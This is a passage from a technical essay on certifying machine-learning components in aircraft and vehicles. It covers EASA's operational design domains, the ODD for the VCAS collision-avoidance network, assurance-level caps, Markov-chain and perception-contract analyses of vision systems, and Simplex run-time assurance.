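Steps 4 and 5 matter because an aircraft's computer often stores numbers less precisely than the workstation on which developers trained the model, and small rounding differences can change a close decision. A good score in step 3 is therefore evidence about the aircraft only if the installed program computes the same thing as the trained model. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, which concerns a processor design for neural networks and its compiler, lists the preservation of a model's meaning among the things that developers of such hardware will have to verify.

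Engineers can also use the W to see where to restart after retraining. They must repeat everything from step 3 on because the weights are new, and step 2 as well if they added data.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

Step 1 depends on a statement of conditions, but the term "operational design domain" (ODD) has different meanings in the car industry and in EASA's usage. In the car industry, an ODD describes the conditions for a whole driving system, as SMIRK's did in specifying clear daylight and an empty road. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the ML constituent inside it. An engineer who moves from cars to aircraft and writes one ODD for the whole system has written what EASA calls an OD, and still needs to write an ODD for each ML constituent.

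The two documents also have different readers. The OD is part of the concept of operations, which describes the system from the users' point of view, so a pilot should be able to understand it. Developers use the constituent's ODD to select, collect and prepare training data, so it must include details a pilot would not normally think about, such as a sensor's resolution or the direction it points.

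The description of the operating conditions also has to include the distribution of each value, meaning how often it occurs, as well as the permitted range. Suppose developers train an aircraft detector on images from dawn to dusk, most of them taken around noon, and an airline then flies mainly at dusk. Every flight is within the stated range, but the detector may do worse than its test score suggested. Werner and colleagues explain that a statistical estimate of how well a model will handle new data is valid only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

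The constituent's ODD is often narrower than the system's OD, because the constituent does only part of the job. But it can be wider, because developers may train a model on conditions the system will never meet if the broader data make the model more accurate or stable.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned essay about EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA regards the pair of domains as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer cannot show which requirement led to an output, but can show that the output arose in conditions for which the developers trained and tested the model. This evidence is weaker than a trace link because it supports confidence in a region of inputs rather than in a line of code.

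### A collision-avoidance system, step by step

EASA's guidance sets objectives for these documents but doesn't prescribe how to write them. Werner and colleagues developed a method for doing so and applied it to PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a mid-air collision and recommends a manoeuvre. PYCASX imitates ACAS X, a family of standardised collision-avoidance systems that look up their advice in precalculated tables. The tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The networks lose some accuracy, which a hybrid "safety net" of networks and small lookup tables can restore.

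The method starts with the concept of operations. PYCASX is a last resort for pilots in European type C airspace, under either instrument or visual flight rules, with no terrain or buildings nearby. Both aircraft must carry ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts their position, speed and altitude, but they do not coordinate with each other. If several aircraft threaten a collision, the system issues the strongest advice, as long as the recommendations don't conflict. The pilot then judges whether the manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out.

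Werner and colleagues then turned this description into an OD. They analysed the surroundings using a six-layer model from the car industry and sorted what they found into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Each line of their table either includes or excludes a condition. The system has to work throughout each included range, such as altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, in every combination with the other included ranges. In an excluded condition, such as adverse weather, the crew must not use the system or must switch it off. The developers assume that anything absent from the table is irrelevant, and they have to validate that assumption later.

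The third step divides the system into functions. PYCASX has to detect other aircraft, decide what to recommend, and present the advice through a display and a loudspeaker. Only the functions that work out the best advice use machine learning. They belong to two constituents: VCAS, which advises on climbing and descending, and HCAS, which advises on turning. Everything else is conventional and stays under the existing standards.

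Each constituent then gets its own ODD, because each learns from different data. The table below compares entries from the system's OD with those for VCAS.

| Condition | OD of the whole system | ODD of the VCAS constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Type C | Type C |
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual | Instrument or visual |
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Left out |
| Other aircraft's altitude relative to own | Not listed | −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
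| Latitude and longitude | −90 to 90° and −180 to 180° | Left out |
| Weather | Adverse conditions excluded | Left out |
| Vertical rate of either aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min |
| Horizontal airspeed of either aircraft | 0 to 600 knots | Left out |
| Vertical rate that own aircraft can reach | At least 2,000 ft/min | At least 2,000 ft/min |
| Turn rate that own aircraft can reach | At least 3° per second | Left out |
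| Time until loss of separation | Not listed | 0 to 60 s |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

Some lines are left out because VCAS does not need them. Its recommendations do not depend on where the aircraft is, so position is left out, as is everything about turning. Terrain is left out because a separate system warns of the ground. Flight rules are kept, although the network does not take them as an input, because they affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters the data should contain.

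In the altitude line, the engineers replaced absolute altitude with relative altitude, because only the difference in height between the two aircraft matters for VCAS. They calculated the new limit from the highest vertical rate and the longest warning time. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, the gap between them closes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. A larger gap could not close within the period that VCAS covers. The HCAS table limits distance to 122,000 feet, which two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each would together cover in a minute.

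The engineers arrived at the last rows of the table by asking what else could affect the constituent's data. They identified the pilot's reaction time from a diagram of one encounter showing each aircraft's position, speed and satellite receiver, and GPS error by examining the sensors. They also searched an existing VCAS dataset for conditions they had missed but found none, because it describes each encounter with only four quantities.

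The finished ODD for VCAS has 16 entries, with extra columns for the sensor that supplies each value and for the value's distribution. The distribution column is marked "constant" where a condition has only one value, but it is mostly empty because developers can fill in the rest only after they collect the data.

Developers then use the ODD to decide what data to collect. They need enough encounters at every relative altitude between the limits, including dangerous encounters that they can obtain only in simulation. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD with an earlier one for the same task, which lists only six ranges and comes from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. They count 16 conditions for HCAS, though their table has 18. One of the additions is the type of aircraft. Without that condition, a developer could fill the dataset with helicopters and still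 comply with the ODD.

### Gaps in the stated ranges

The VCAS table also shows how a precise ODD can be wrong. Its entry for reaction time is zero seconds, so every human pilot is outside the ODD. Werner and colleagues took the figure from earlier research and acknowledge that the system could warn pilots earlier if it allowed for the delay. The table also sets GPS error to zero, on the grounds that large errors are rare at high altitude and come from unusual causes such as solar storms. The concept of operations describes a system for European airspace, but the OD includes every latitude and longitude on Earth. None of this would be acceptable in a product, but a reviewer can find all three problems in a few minutes, which would not be possible if they were encoded only in a network's weights.

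The format also allows every combination of the included ranges, so the OD covers an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with no airspeed, climbing at 5,000 feet per minute. The format cannot express a condition that depends on time or on another condition, such as an altitude limit that applies only under visual flight rules. Werner and colleagues leave such conditions to future versions. They suggest using SysML version 2 to give the table a formally defined syntax, which it lacks. Engineers could then more easily translate an ODD into a formal language and have software check it for contradictions. SysML version 2 might also help with dependent conditions, since its constraints can contain "if" and "and".

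The match with SysML is close, because an ODD is a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings, and a SysML requirement already has a place for those. With invented names, and only two of the ranges, a requirement on VCAS might look like this:

```
requirement def VerticalAdvice {
    subject vcas : VerticalConstituent;
    assume constraint { vcas.relativeAltitude >= -10000 [ft]
        and vcas.relativeAltitude <= 10000 [ft] }
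    assume constraint { vcas.timeToLossOfSeparation <= 60 [s] }
    require constraint { vcas.advice == vcas.tableAdvice }
}
```

If an assumption fails, for instance because the other aircraft is 12,000 feet above, VCAS meets this requirement whatever it recommends, as with the ground vehicle's radar requirement. The engineers therefore need a monitor that detects when conditions leave the ODD, and EASA calls for such monitoring in its guidance. The monitor won't check for a condition that the ODD omits, which is Werner and colleagues' strongest argument for a long list of conditions.

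A monitor for VCAS is simple to build because it compares a few numbers with their limits. The requirement is also simple to write, because the original lookup table contains the right answer for each encounter it covers. In the first section's terms, VCAS has a nearly complete specification, and its main problems are opacity and statistical error. A camera that looks for runways or other aircraft has no such table. Its developers would have to describe haze, glare, dirt on the lens and the look of a runway after rain, and then build a monitor that recognises these conditions from the same images that cause the detector to make mistakes. Werner and colleagues recommend trying their method on a task that depends more on data and that no existing standard covers. So far, the example shows only that engineers can carry operating conditions from a system to its constituent in an easy case.

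Their validation is also modest. They checked the result against 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and judged that it fully met eight and partly met three. This check covered only paperwork, and they did not train a network from the new ODD or test whether it would outperform one trained from the six ranges.

### The European proposals and the American roadmap

None of this is binding yet. EASA has published its thinking in a series of concept papers, and it describes Issue 02, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Applicants may still encounter these objectives, because EASA may refer to the paper in the documents that set the terms for certifying a particular product.

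The concept papers sort systems by AI level, which describes how people and the machine share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. AI level is easy to confuse with assurance level, which describes the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system can need a high assurance level if its bad advice would lead a pilot to fly into a mountain.

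On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed regulatory text on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, leaves generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

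EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). The regulator is exploring techniques that the industry standard, ED-324, does not yet cover. The industry expects EASA to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, so that a company can show that it meets the rules by following the standard. The developer of a planner trained by reinforcement learning would have EASA's objectives but no agreed standard for meeting them.

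The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. It favours starting with lower-risk uses, gaining experience step by step and relying on industry standards where possible. It is a plan of work and sets no requirements for applicants. The roadmap fits well with ED-324, since issue 1 admits only fixed models at the lower assurance levels. If the FAA and EASA both accept the joint standard, a manufacturer could use much of the same evidence for both.

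### Whether to stop at level C

The committee says it set the cap because the technology is new and the cap keeps unknown problems away from functions where they could do the most harm. It describes the whole standard as incremental and cautious.

There is also a statistical reason. Certification guidance for large aeroplanes expects a major failure no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. For conventional software, engineers rely on disciplined development, including tracing each requirement to the code, rather than on testing to show that it meets these figures. A learned component lacks that trace, so the safety argument has to depend more on its measured performance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000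 hours of representative testing without a failure, which is conceivable with a good simulator. At level B, the next level up, the figure is 30 million hours, and small differences between the simulator and real flight would matter far more.

The case against the cap is that it could exclude learned components that would make flying safer. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation on EASA's plans, lists uses such as spotting other aircraft by camera, guiding a landing by sight, detecting intrusions on a runway, and helping drones to detect and avoid traffic. Engineers struggle to write conventional software for these jobs, and failures in some of them could kill people. EASA acknowledges that certain AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. If a camera would prevent more runway collisions than it causes, more people would die if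 it were kept out of the cockpit, but a hazard assessment of the camera does not count those deaths.

How much the cap excludes depends on whether a pilot can catch the component's mistakes. A camera-based landing aid may stay at level C if the pilot can see the runway and ignore the aid. On an aircraft with nobody aboard, the same aid may need a more stringent level than the cap allows. The draft standard covers uncrewed aircraft, but the cap is likely to exclude the most components on them.

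The cap may even exclude the DLR's example. Werner and colleagues do not give PYCASX an assurance level, but wrong advice could steer an aircraft into the one it is trying to avoid. If a hazard assessment rated that failure as hazardous, developers could not use issue 1 for VCAS, although VCAS is about as well specified as a learned component can be. The cap applies however well a component is specified, so it covers a network that imitates a known table as well as one that detects runways in rain.

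Developers have two possible ways around the limit. They can give the critical part of the job to conventional equipment, so that the learned part needs only level C. They may also be able to have the system's required assurance level lowered. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let EASA lower it by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for catastrophic failures. ED-324 might then cover some level B functions. Demonstrating the benefit would be difficult, because a developer would need evidence of it before the system is in service.

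The cap is defensible for a first issue on present evidence, because nobody has a service record for learned components at level C or above. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule, or if it ignores how completely engineers can specify the task. Proposed Issue 03 reportedly also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. A landing camera could run this way on ordinary airline flights for years while engineers compare its output with where each aircraft touched down.

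## Describing a learned component by its error rates and contracts

A camera that ran for years in shadow operation would leave a long record of the errors in its estimates. Researchers in formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that a design has a given property, treat such a record as a description of the component. Because they cannot write down how an image leads to an estimate, they measure how often the estimates are wrong and by how much, then analyse the system with those figures in place of the component.

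Engineers can describe a learned component with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each output in each true situation. For example, a detector might report a person in 95 per cent of the frames where one is in view. They can also use a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, a contract might guarantee that, in daylight, the estimated distance is within three metres of the true one.

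### Turning test results into a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the first approach to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from a camera picture. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

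The team replaced the camera and the network with tables of error rates. They divided position into five bands and heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images, and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. The one for heading looks like this:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right | Images |
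|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Each percentage is a count divided by the total for its row. The team used these percentages as probabilities in a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step the aircraft has a true position and heading, and the matrices give the probability of each estimate. The controller chooses a command for that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next position and heading.

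Two steps can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. Because of the network's errors, the controller continues straight only 61 per cent of the time. It turns right 27 per cent of the time and left 12 per cent. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The network's estimate is then wrong enough 3.7 per cent of the time to make the controller turn right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The chance of this failure within two commands is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. That is very high, partly because the grid is so coarse that two consecutive right turns from straight ahead always count as a violation.

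A program called a model checker adds up all such paths. It took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps, because the size of the chain depends on the number of bands and not on the network's 24 layers. The analysis therefore works even though the network is opaque. After retraining, engineers can run the new network on labelled images, replace the numbers and repeat the calculation.

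The matrices are also useful on their own. When the aircraft was on the centre line, the network placed it in the correct band 84 per cent of the time, but when the aircraft was in the leftmost band, the figure was only 25 per cent. In 38 per cent of those leftmost images, the network reported that the aircraft was on the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained the network mainly on images from aircraft following the line.

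The measured percentages are only estimates of the true probabilities, so the team also calculated confidence intervals for the risk of failure. This calculation was much slower and could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. The team also had to ignore errors that never occurred in the data.

In *An Analysis and Simulation Framework for Systems with Classification Components*, Bedini, Jungebloud and colleagues (2024) present a modelling language in which a classifier is a type of component that carries its confusion matrix. The engineer also enters how often each kind of object occurs in a given environment. Software translates the model into a stochastic Petri net, a formal model of randomly timed events, and simulates it. A component can hold several matrices, so engineers can compare versions of a network in the same design. The team created a new language rather than extending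 SysML because they wanted full control over what each element means. Engineers who already have a SysML model would have to maintain a second model.

### Deriving what the network must get right

A contract lets engineers analyse a system in two halves. In the taxiing example, one half is the controller and the aircraft, and the other is the camera and the network. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines them with a simple rule:

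- The controller and aircraft stay safe whenever the network's estimates satisfy assumption A.
- The camera and network always produce estimates that satisfy A.
- Therefore the whole system stays safe.

Engineers can prove the first line with established tools, because everything in that half of the system is conventional. They can also calculate the assumption A. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for the taxiing aircraft without using the network. They allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, found every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation, and excluded those sequences. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, so any network that keeps the aircraft safe will satisfy it.

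From this they extracted requirements on single images. The network can give nine answers, combining three bands for position with three for heading. When the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, only one answer is correct, but three are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left. The pedestrian detector lacked this kind of low-level requirement. The requirement comes from what the controller needs, so nobody has to define what a taxiway looks like. The team's industrial partner uses these results to help work out requirements for its networks.

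The second line of the argument remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because it would need a mathematical model of the network, the camera and the weather. They used measured error rates to estimate the probability that the network would break a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's own estimates. That probability approached 1 as the taxi run got longer. The assumption is therefore more useful for testing a network, or for building a monitor that catches its errors, than as a claim about the network.

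### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed a contract for components that estimate a quantity. A perception contract limits how far each estimate may stray from the truth. For every true state *x*, it gives a set *M(x)* of permitted estimates, usually everything within a certain radius of a central value. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the component's actual estimate is in *M(x)*.
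- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if the component returns any value in *M(x)*, at every moment.

If both hold, the system is safe. A larger radius makes conformance easier and correctness harder.

Suppose the ground vehicle had no radar and used a network to estimate a person's distance from the camera image. Its contract, with invented names and numbers, might look like this in SysML:

```
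requirement def DistanceEstimate {
    subject camera : PersonCamera;
    assume constraint { camera.illuminance >= 1000 [lx] }
    require constraint { abs(camera.estimate - camera.trueDistance)
        <= 1 [m] + 0.05 * camera.trueDistance }
}
```

At 40 metres, the contract allows the estimate to be wrong by up to 3 metres. If the vehicle brakes whenever the estimate is 40 metres or less, it will start braking by the time the person is 37 metres away, because even the largest permitted error at that distance gives an estimate below 40. The contract is correct if the vehicle can stop within 37 metres, which engineers can prove from its speed and brakes. Testers can check whether the network meets the contract by comparing its estimates with measured distances.

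A learned component usually meets its contract most of the time, but not always. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) used an early version of the contract method. It started from the errors that a lane-keeping car could safely tolerate and measured how often a real network stayed within them. When the researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into small enough regions, the network stayed within the tolerated errors more than 90 per cent of the time in several of them. The researchers warn against treating this figure as the probability that the car is safe, because it depends on how they chose the test images.

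*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and has to stay within a narrowing corridor. The team varied the brightness and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go under that contract. If the aircraft could leave the corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and tries again.

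The team used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples it needed. To avoid overstating the conformance rate by more than ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it needs *n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples. The team chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, which gives about 34,500, and used 40,000.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm produced a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor, and 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates conformed to it. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted lighting succeeded, while eight of ten in the rejected lighting failed. The set of accepted conditions has an irregular shape because the effect of the sun's angle depended on brightness. At normal brightness, the sun at certain angles caused glare that hid the runway markings, but in dim light it helped at the same angles. The table of operating conditions for VCAS, the collision-avoidance network in the previous section,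 could not express this dependence.

The proof requires every estimate to conform, but about one in thirteen did not, so it applies only to an aircraft whose camera-based estimates are more accurate than this one's. The evidence about the real perception software comes from the 30 landings.

A vehicle also cannot check a perception contract as it drives, because it has no access to the true distance. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, instead use the contract in reverse, to find which true distances could have produced a given estimate. In the example above, an estimate of 43 metres could come from any true distance between 40 and 46 metres, so a cautious vehicle would act as if the person were 40 metres away. The team learned the reversed contract from data, using another neural network, and tested the method on simulated cruise control in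 various kinds of weather. The correction prevented violations in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement. Trips took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. The researchers suspect that the correction failed in the other 12 scenarios because the contract did not fully hold.

### Writing uncertainty into SysML version 2

The SysML fragment above has a place for an error limit but not for a probability. In 2024, OMG published a standard vocabulary for uncertainty called PSUM (Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling). *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* adds it to the language as an extension named PSUM-SysMLv2. Engineers can use its labels to mark an element as uncertain and record the uncertainty's source, effects and size. They can also record whether it comes from chance or missing knowledge, and whether more information would reduce it.

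In one example, the model describes a cruise-control system whose radar may be blocked. It contains two possible responses to the same signal: the software chooses a speed if the radar is clear and keeps waiting if it is blocked. The engineer attaches a high collision risk to waiting. Both responses link to the radar's condition, so a reviewer can trace the risk back to its cause.

In another example, a fuel-economy analysis had assumed a wheel diameter of exactly 33 inches. The engineers recorded an error of 1.5 per cent and replaced that value with a range from 32.505 to 33.495 inches. They could record a detector's miss rate similarly, since accuracy is one of the quantities the extension supports. But the paper gives a measured error only for the wheel. The cruise-control model labels its cameras as having insufficient resolution and gives no figure.

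The extension's inventors tried it on seven existing models totalling 3,685 lines. They marked 115 elements as uncertain, 55 of them in a model of a mining spaceship from an online game. They also identified 91 sources of uncertainty and classed 87 as non-deterministic, typically parts or connections that might or might not be working. The labels evidently suit many kinds of model, but the inventors added them by hand and did not measure whether the labels helped anyone find a fault. They acknowledge that they still need evidence of the benefits for analysis.

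The case studies trace how one failure leads to another but don't calculate how likely the chain is. Reliability engineers normally do this in separate software. *Bridging The Gap Between MBSE And Reliability Analysis* (Cvijic, Harrison and Marotta, 2026) points out that someone then has to rebuild the system model in that software, and that the analysis quickly becomes outdated as the design changes. *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2025) proposes using SysML diagrams to derive fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. It separately discusses common-cause failures, in which a single event causes several things to fail together. A single learned component can have such failures, because the same condition can spoil one image after another.

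### Five missed frames in a row

Suppose the ground vehicle's detector misses a person in 5 per cent of frames, and the vehicle fails to brake only if the detector misses five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million encounters.

Suppose the sun is behind the person in 1 per cent of encounters, and the detector misses 90 per cent of frames in those encounters. The overall miss rate stays at 5 per cent if the detector misses about 4.1 per cent of frames in all other encounters.

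| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Frames missed | Chance of missing five in a row | Failures per million encounters overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlit | 1% | 90% | 59% | 5,905 |
| Other | 99% | 4.1% | About 1 in 8 million | 0.1 |
| All | 100% | 5% | 0.6% | 5,905 |

The vehicle now fails in about 0.6 per cent of encounters, nearly 19,000 times as often as before, although the detector's overall miss rate has not changed. The original calculation averaged the miss rates and then raised the result to the fifth power, but it should have raised each rate to the fifth power before averaging. Both cases would satisfy a requirement that the detector miss no more than 5 per cent of frames.

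The numbers are invented, but real detectors also make more errors in some conditions than in others. SMIRK, the simulated braking system in the first section, missed pedestrians far more often at the edge of the image, and a pedestrian near the edge in one frame will usually still be there in the next. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's vision system caused the most problems near the sides of the runway, and whether the aircraft taxied safely depended heavily on where it started.

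The Markov chain for TaxiNet handles part of this problem. Its error rates depend on the aircraft's position, so it accounts for the network's poor performance near the edge. But it has no state for lighting. Glare might affect every image during a taxi run, but at a given position the chain draws each error independently of earlier ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a fixed distribution of images and independent test samples. To keep the chain simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other.

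### How many tests a small failure rate needs

Testers can count failed encounters directly instead of multiplying frame error rates, but they need many encounters. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 0.05. So *pn* must be at least −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, which means testers need about 3/*p* encounters without a failure.

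Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if there is one failure. Confirming the figure of 3 in 10 million would take nearly 10 million encounters. The same rule gave the 300,000 test hours for a "major" failure in aviation.

It also shows that some of the results above establish little. Thirty successful landings can rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. TaxiNet never output "right" for the 2,101 images where the aircraft was heading left, so the Markov chain gives that error a probability of zero, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent.

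The rule holds only for independent trials. If each group of five frames comes from a single encounter, with the same person in the same light, 30,000 frames count as at most 6,000 independent trials.

The test encounters also have to be representative of those in service. About 300 of 30,000 representative encounters would be backlit, and the vehicle would fail in roughly 177 of them. But if the testers worked only under cloud, they would almost certainly see no failures and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, when in service it would be about 60 times that. Strictly, they would also have to restart the count after each retraining.

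### What proponents reply

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the useful properties of their algorithm depend on images in service having the same distribution as the samples. They call for ways to detect when the distribution has changed.

One remedy is to give each condition its own error rates. If the model has a separate state for backlight, it produces the correct figure of 0.6 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to analyse the aircraft in different scenarios and combine the results. The remedy works only for conditions that engineers think to include.

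Contracts handle correlated errors better because they do not assume that errors are independent. The correctness proof covers every sequence of permitted estimates, including five bad ones in a row. The difficulty is then in meeting the contract. A detector that misses 90 per cent of backlit frames breaks any useful contract for those encounters, so engineers would have to exclude backlight from the contract's conditions, as Li and colleagues' algorithm excluded glare. The vehicle would then have to recognise backlight and respond in some other way.

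Correlated errors can also mislead engineers who use rough probabilities only to choose between designs, which is partly what Bedini and colleagues built their framework for. Suppose a faster camera would give the ground vehicle five chances to see a person instead of three. If errors were independent, this would reduce failures by a factor of 400. In the backlit example it would reduce them by only 20 per cent. An engineer who trusted the independent figure might buy the faster camera when the vehicle needs a sensor that works facing the sun.

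## Surrounding a learned component with conventional safeguards

Adding a sensor that works facing the sun would make the ground vehicle safer, because a part other than the learned detector could detect the person and brake, even though that detector would be as unreliable as before. Some engineers base their whole safety argument on this approach. They argue that if a simple, verified part keeps the vehicle safe whatever the learned component outputs, nobody needs to specify the learned component completely or prove anything about it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority, so that it acts only while the assumptions behind its safety argument hold.

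Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its best-known success, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, contains no machine learning. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. NASA credits it with saving ten pilots. The safeguard here surrounds a pilot, whose behaviour cannot be verified, but the same design would work around a neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

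### The Simplex design

Most of these systems descend from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely and update them while a system was running. It has four elements:

1. A complex controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
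2. A trusted backup performs less well, but it is simple enough to verify.
3. A monitor checks the state of the system and the complex controller's commands.
4. A switching rule determines which controller the system obeys.

The switching rule is the hardest part to get right, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out. It must switch before the system becomes unsafe, because afterwards the backup may be unable to help. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command only if it would leave the system in a recoverable state, and otherwise selects the backup. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller does. This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it still holds after retraining.

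The calculation has to include the time the switch takes. Suppose the ground vehicle drives at 10 metres per second and its backup system slows it at 5 metres per second squared, which stops it in 10 metres. Sensing, deciding and building up brake pressure take half a second, during which the vehicle travels another 5 metres. With a 2-metre margin, the monitor must switch when an obstacle is 17 metres away. An engineer who forgot the half-second would set the threshold at 12 metres, but the vehicle would need 15 to stop. At 20 metres per second the correct threshold is 52 metres, so the threshold has to depend on speed.

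The monitor can also return control once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If it did so at exactly 17 metres, control might switch back and forth many times a second, so engineers would choose a larger distance for returning control.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to the backup. The first verifies it thoroughly in advance. The second needs no prior proof, because the system checks each backup trajectory during operation and can always fall back on the last one that passed. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that the second approach is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes output unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s.

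### Moving the requirement in the system model

In a system model, Simplex adds parts and moves the safety requirement from one part to another. The fragment below, with invented names, shows this for the ground vehicle, whose driving software contains the learned detector.

```
part def GuardedVehicle {
    part driving : DrivingSoftware;
    part monitor : SafetyMonitor;
    part backup : EmergencyBrake;
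    part selector : CommandSwitch;
}
requirement def SwitchInTime {
    subject monitor : SafetyMonitor;
    assume constraint { monitor.speed <= 10 [m/s] }
    require constraint { monitor.distance > 17 [m] or monitor.selectsBackup }
}
part vehicle : GuardedVehicle;
satisfy requirement switchInTime : SwitchInTime by vehicle.monitor;
```

The requirement now concerns a distance and a speed, as the radar requirement did, so engineers can trace it to code and test it at the boundary. Nobody has to define a person. The assurance level moves with the requirement:

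| Part | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Never hit a person (high level) | Complete the route with few needless stops (low level) |
| Monitor and switch | Not present | Select the backup in time (high level) |
| Backup | Not present | Stop within 10 metres (high level) |

With a monitor and a backup, a developer might keep a learned part within aviation's proposed cap at level C. The lower level is justified only for failures that the monitor can detect and the backup can correct, so engineers first need a thorough list of hazards. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Heiner, Busse and colleagues (2022) used a formal hazard analysis to derive safety constraints for a neural-network autopilot in formation flight.

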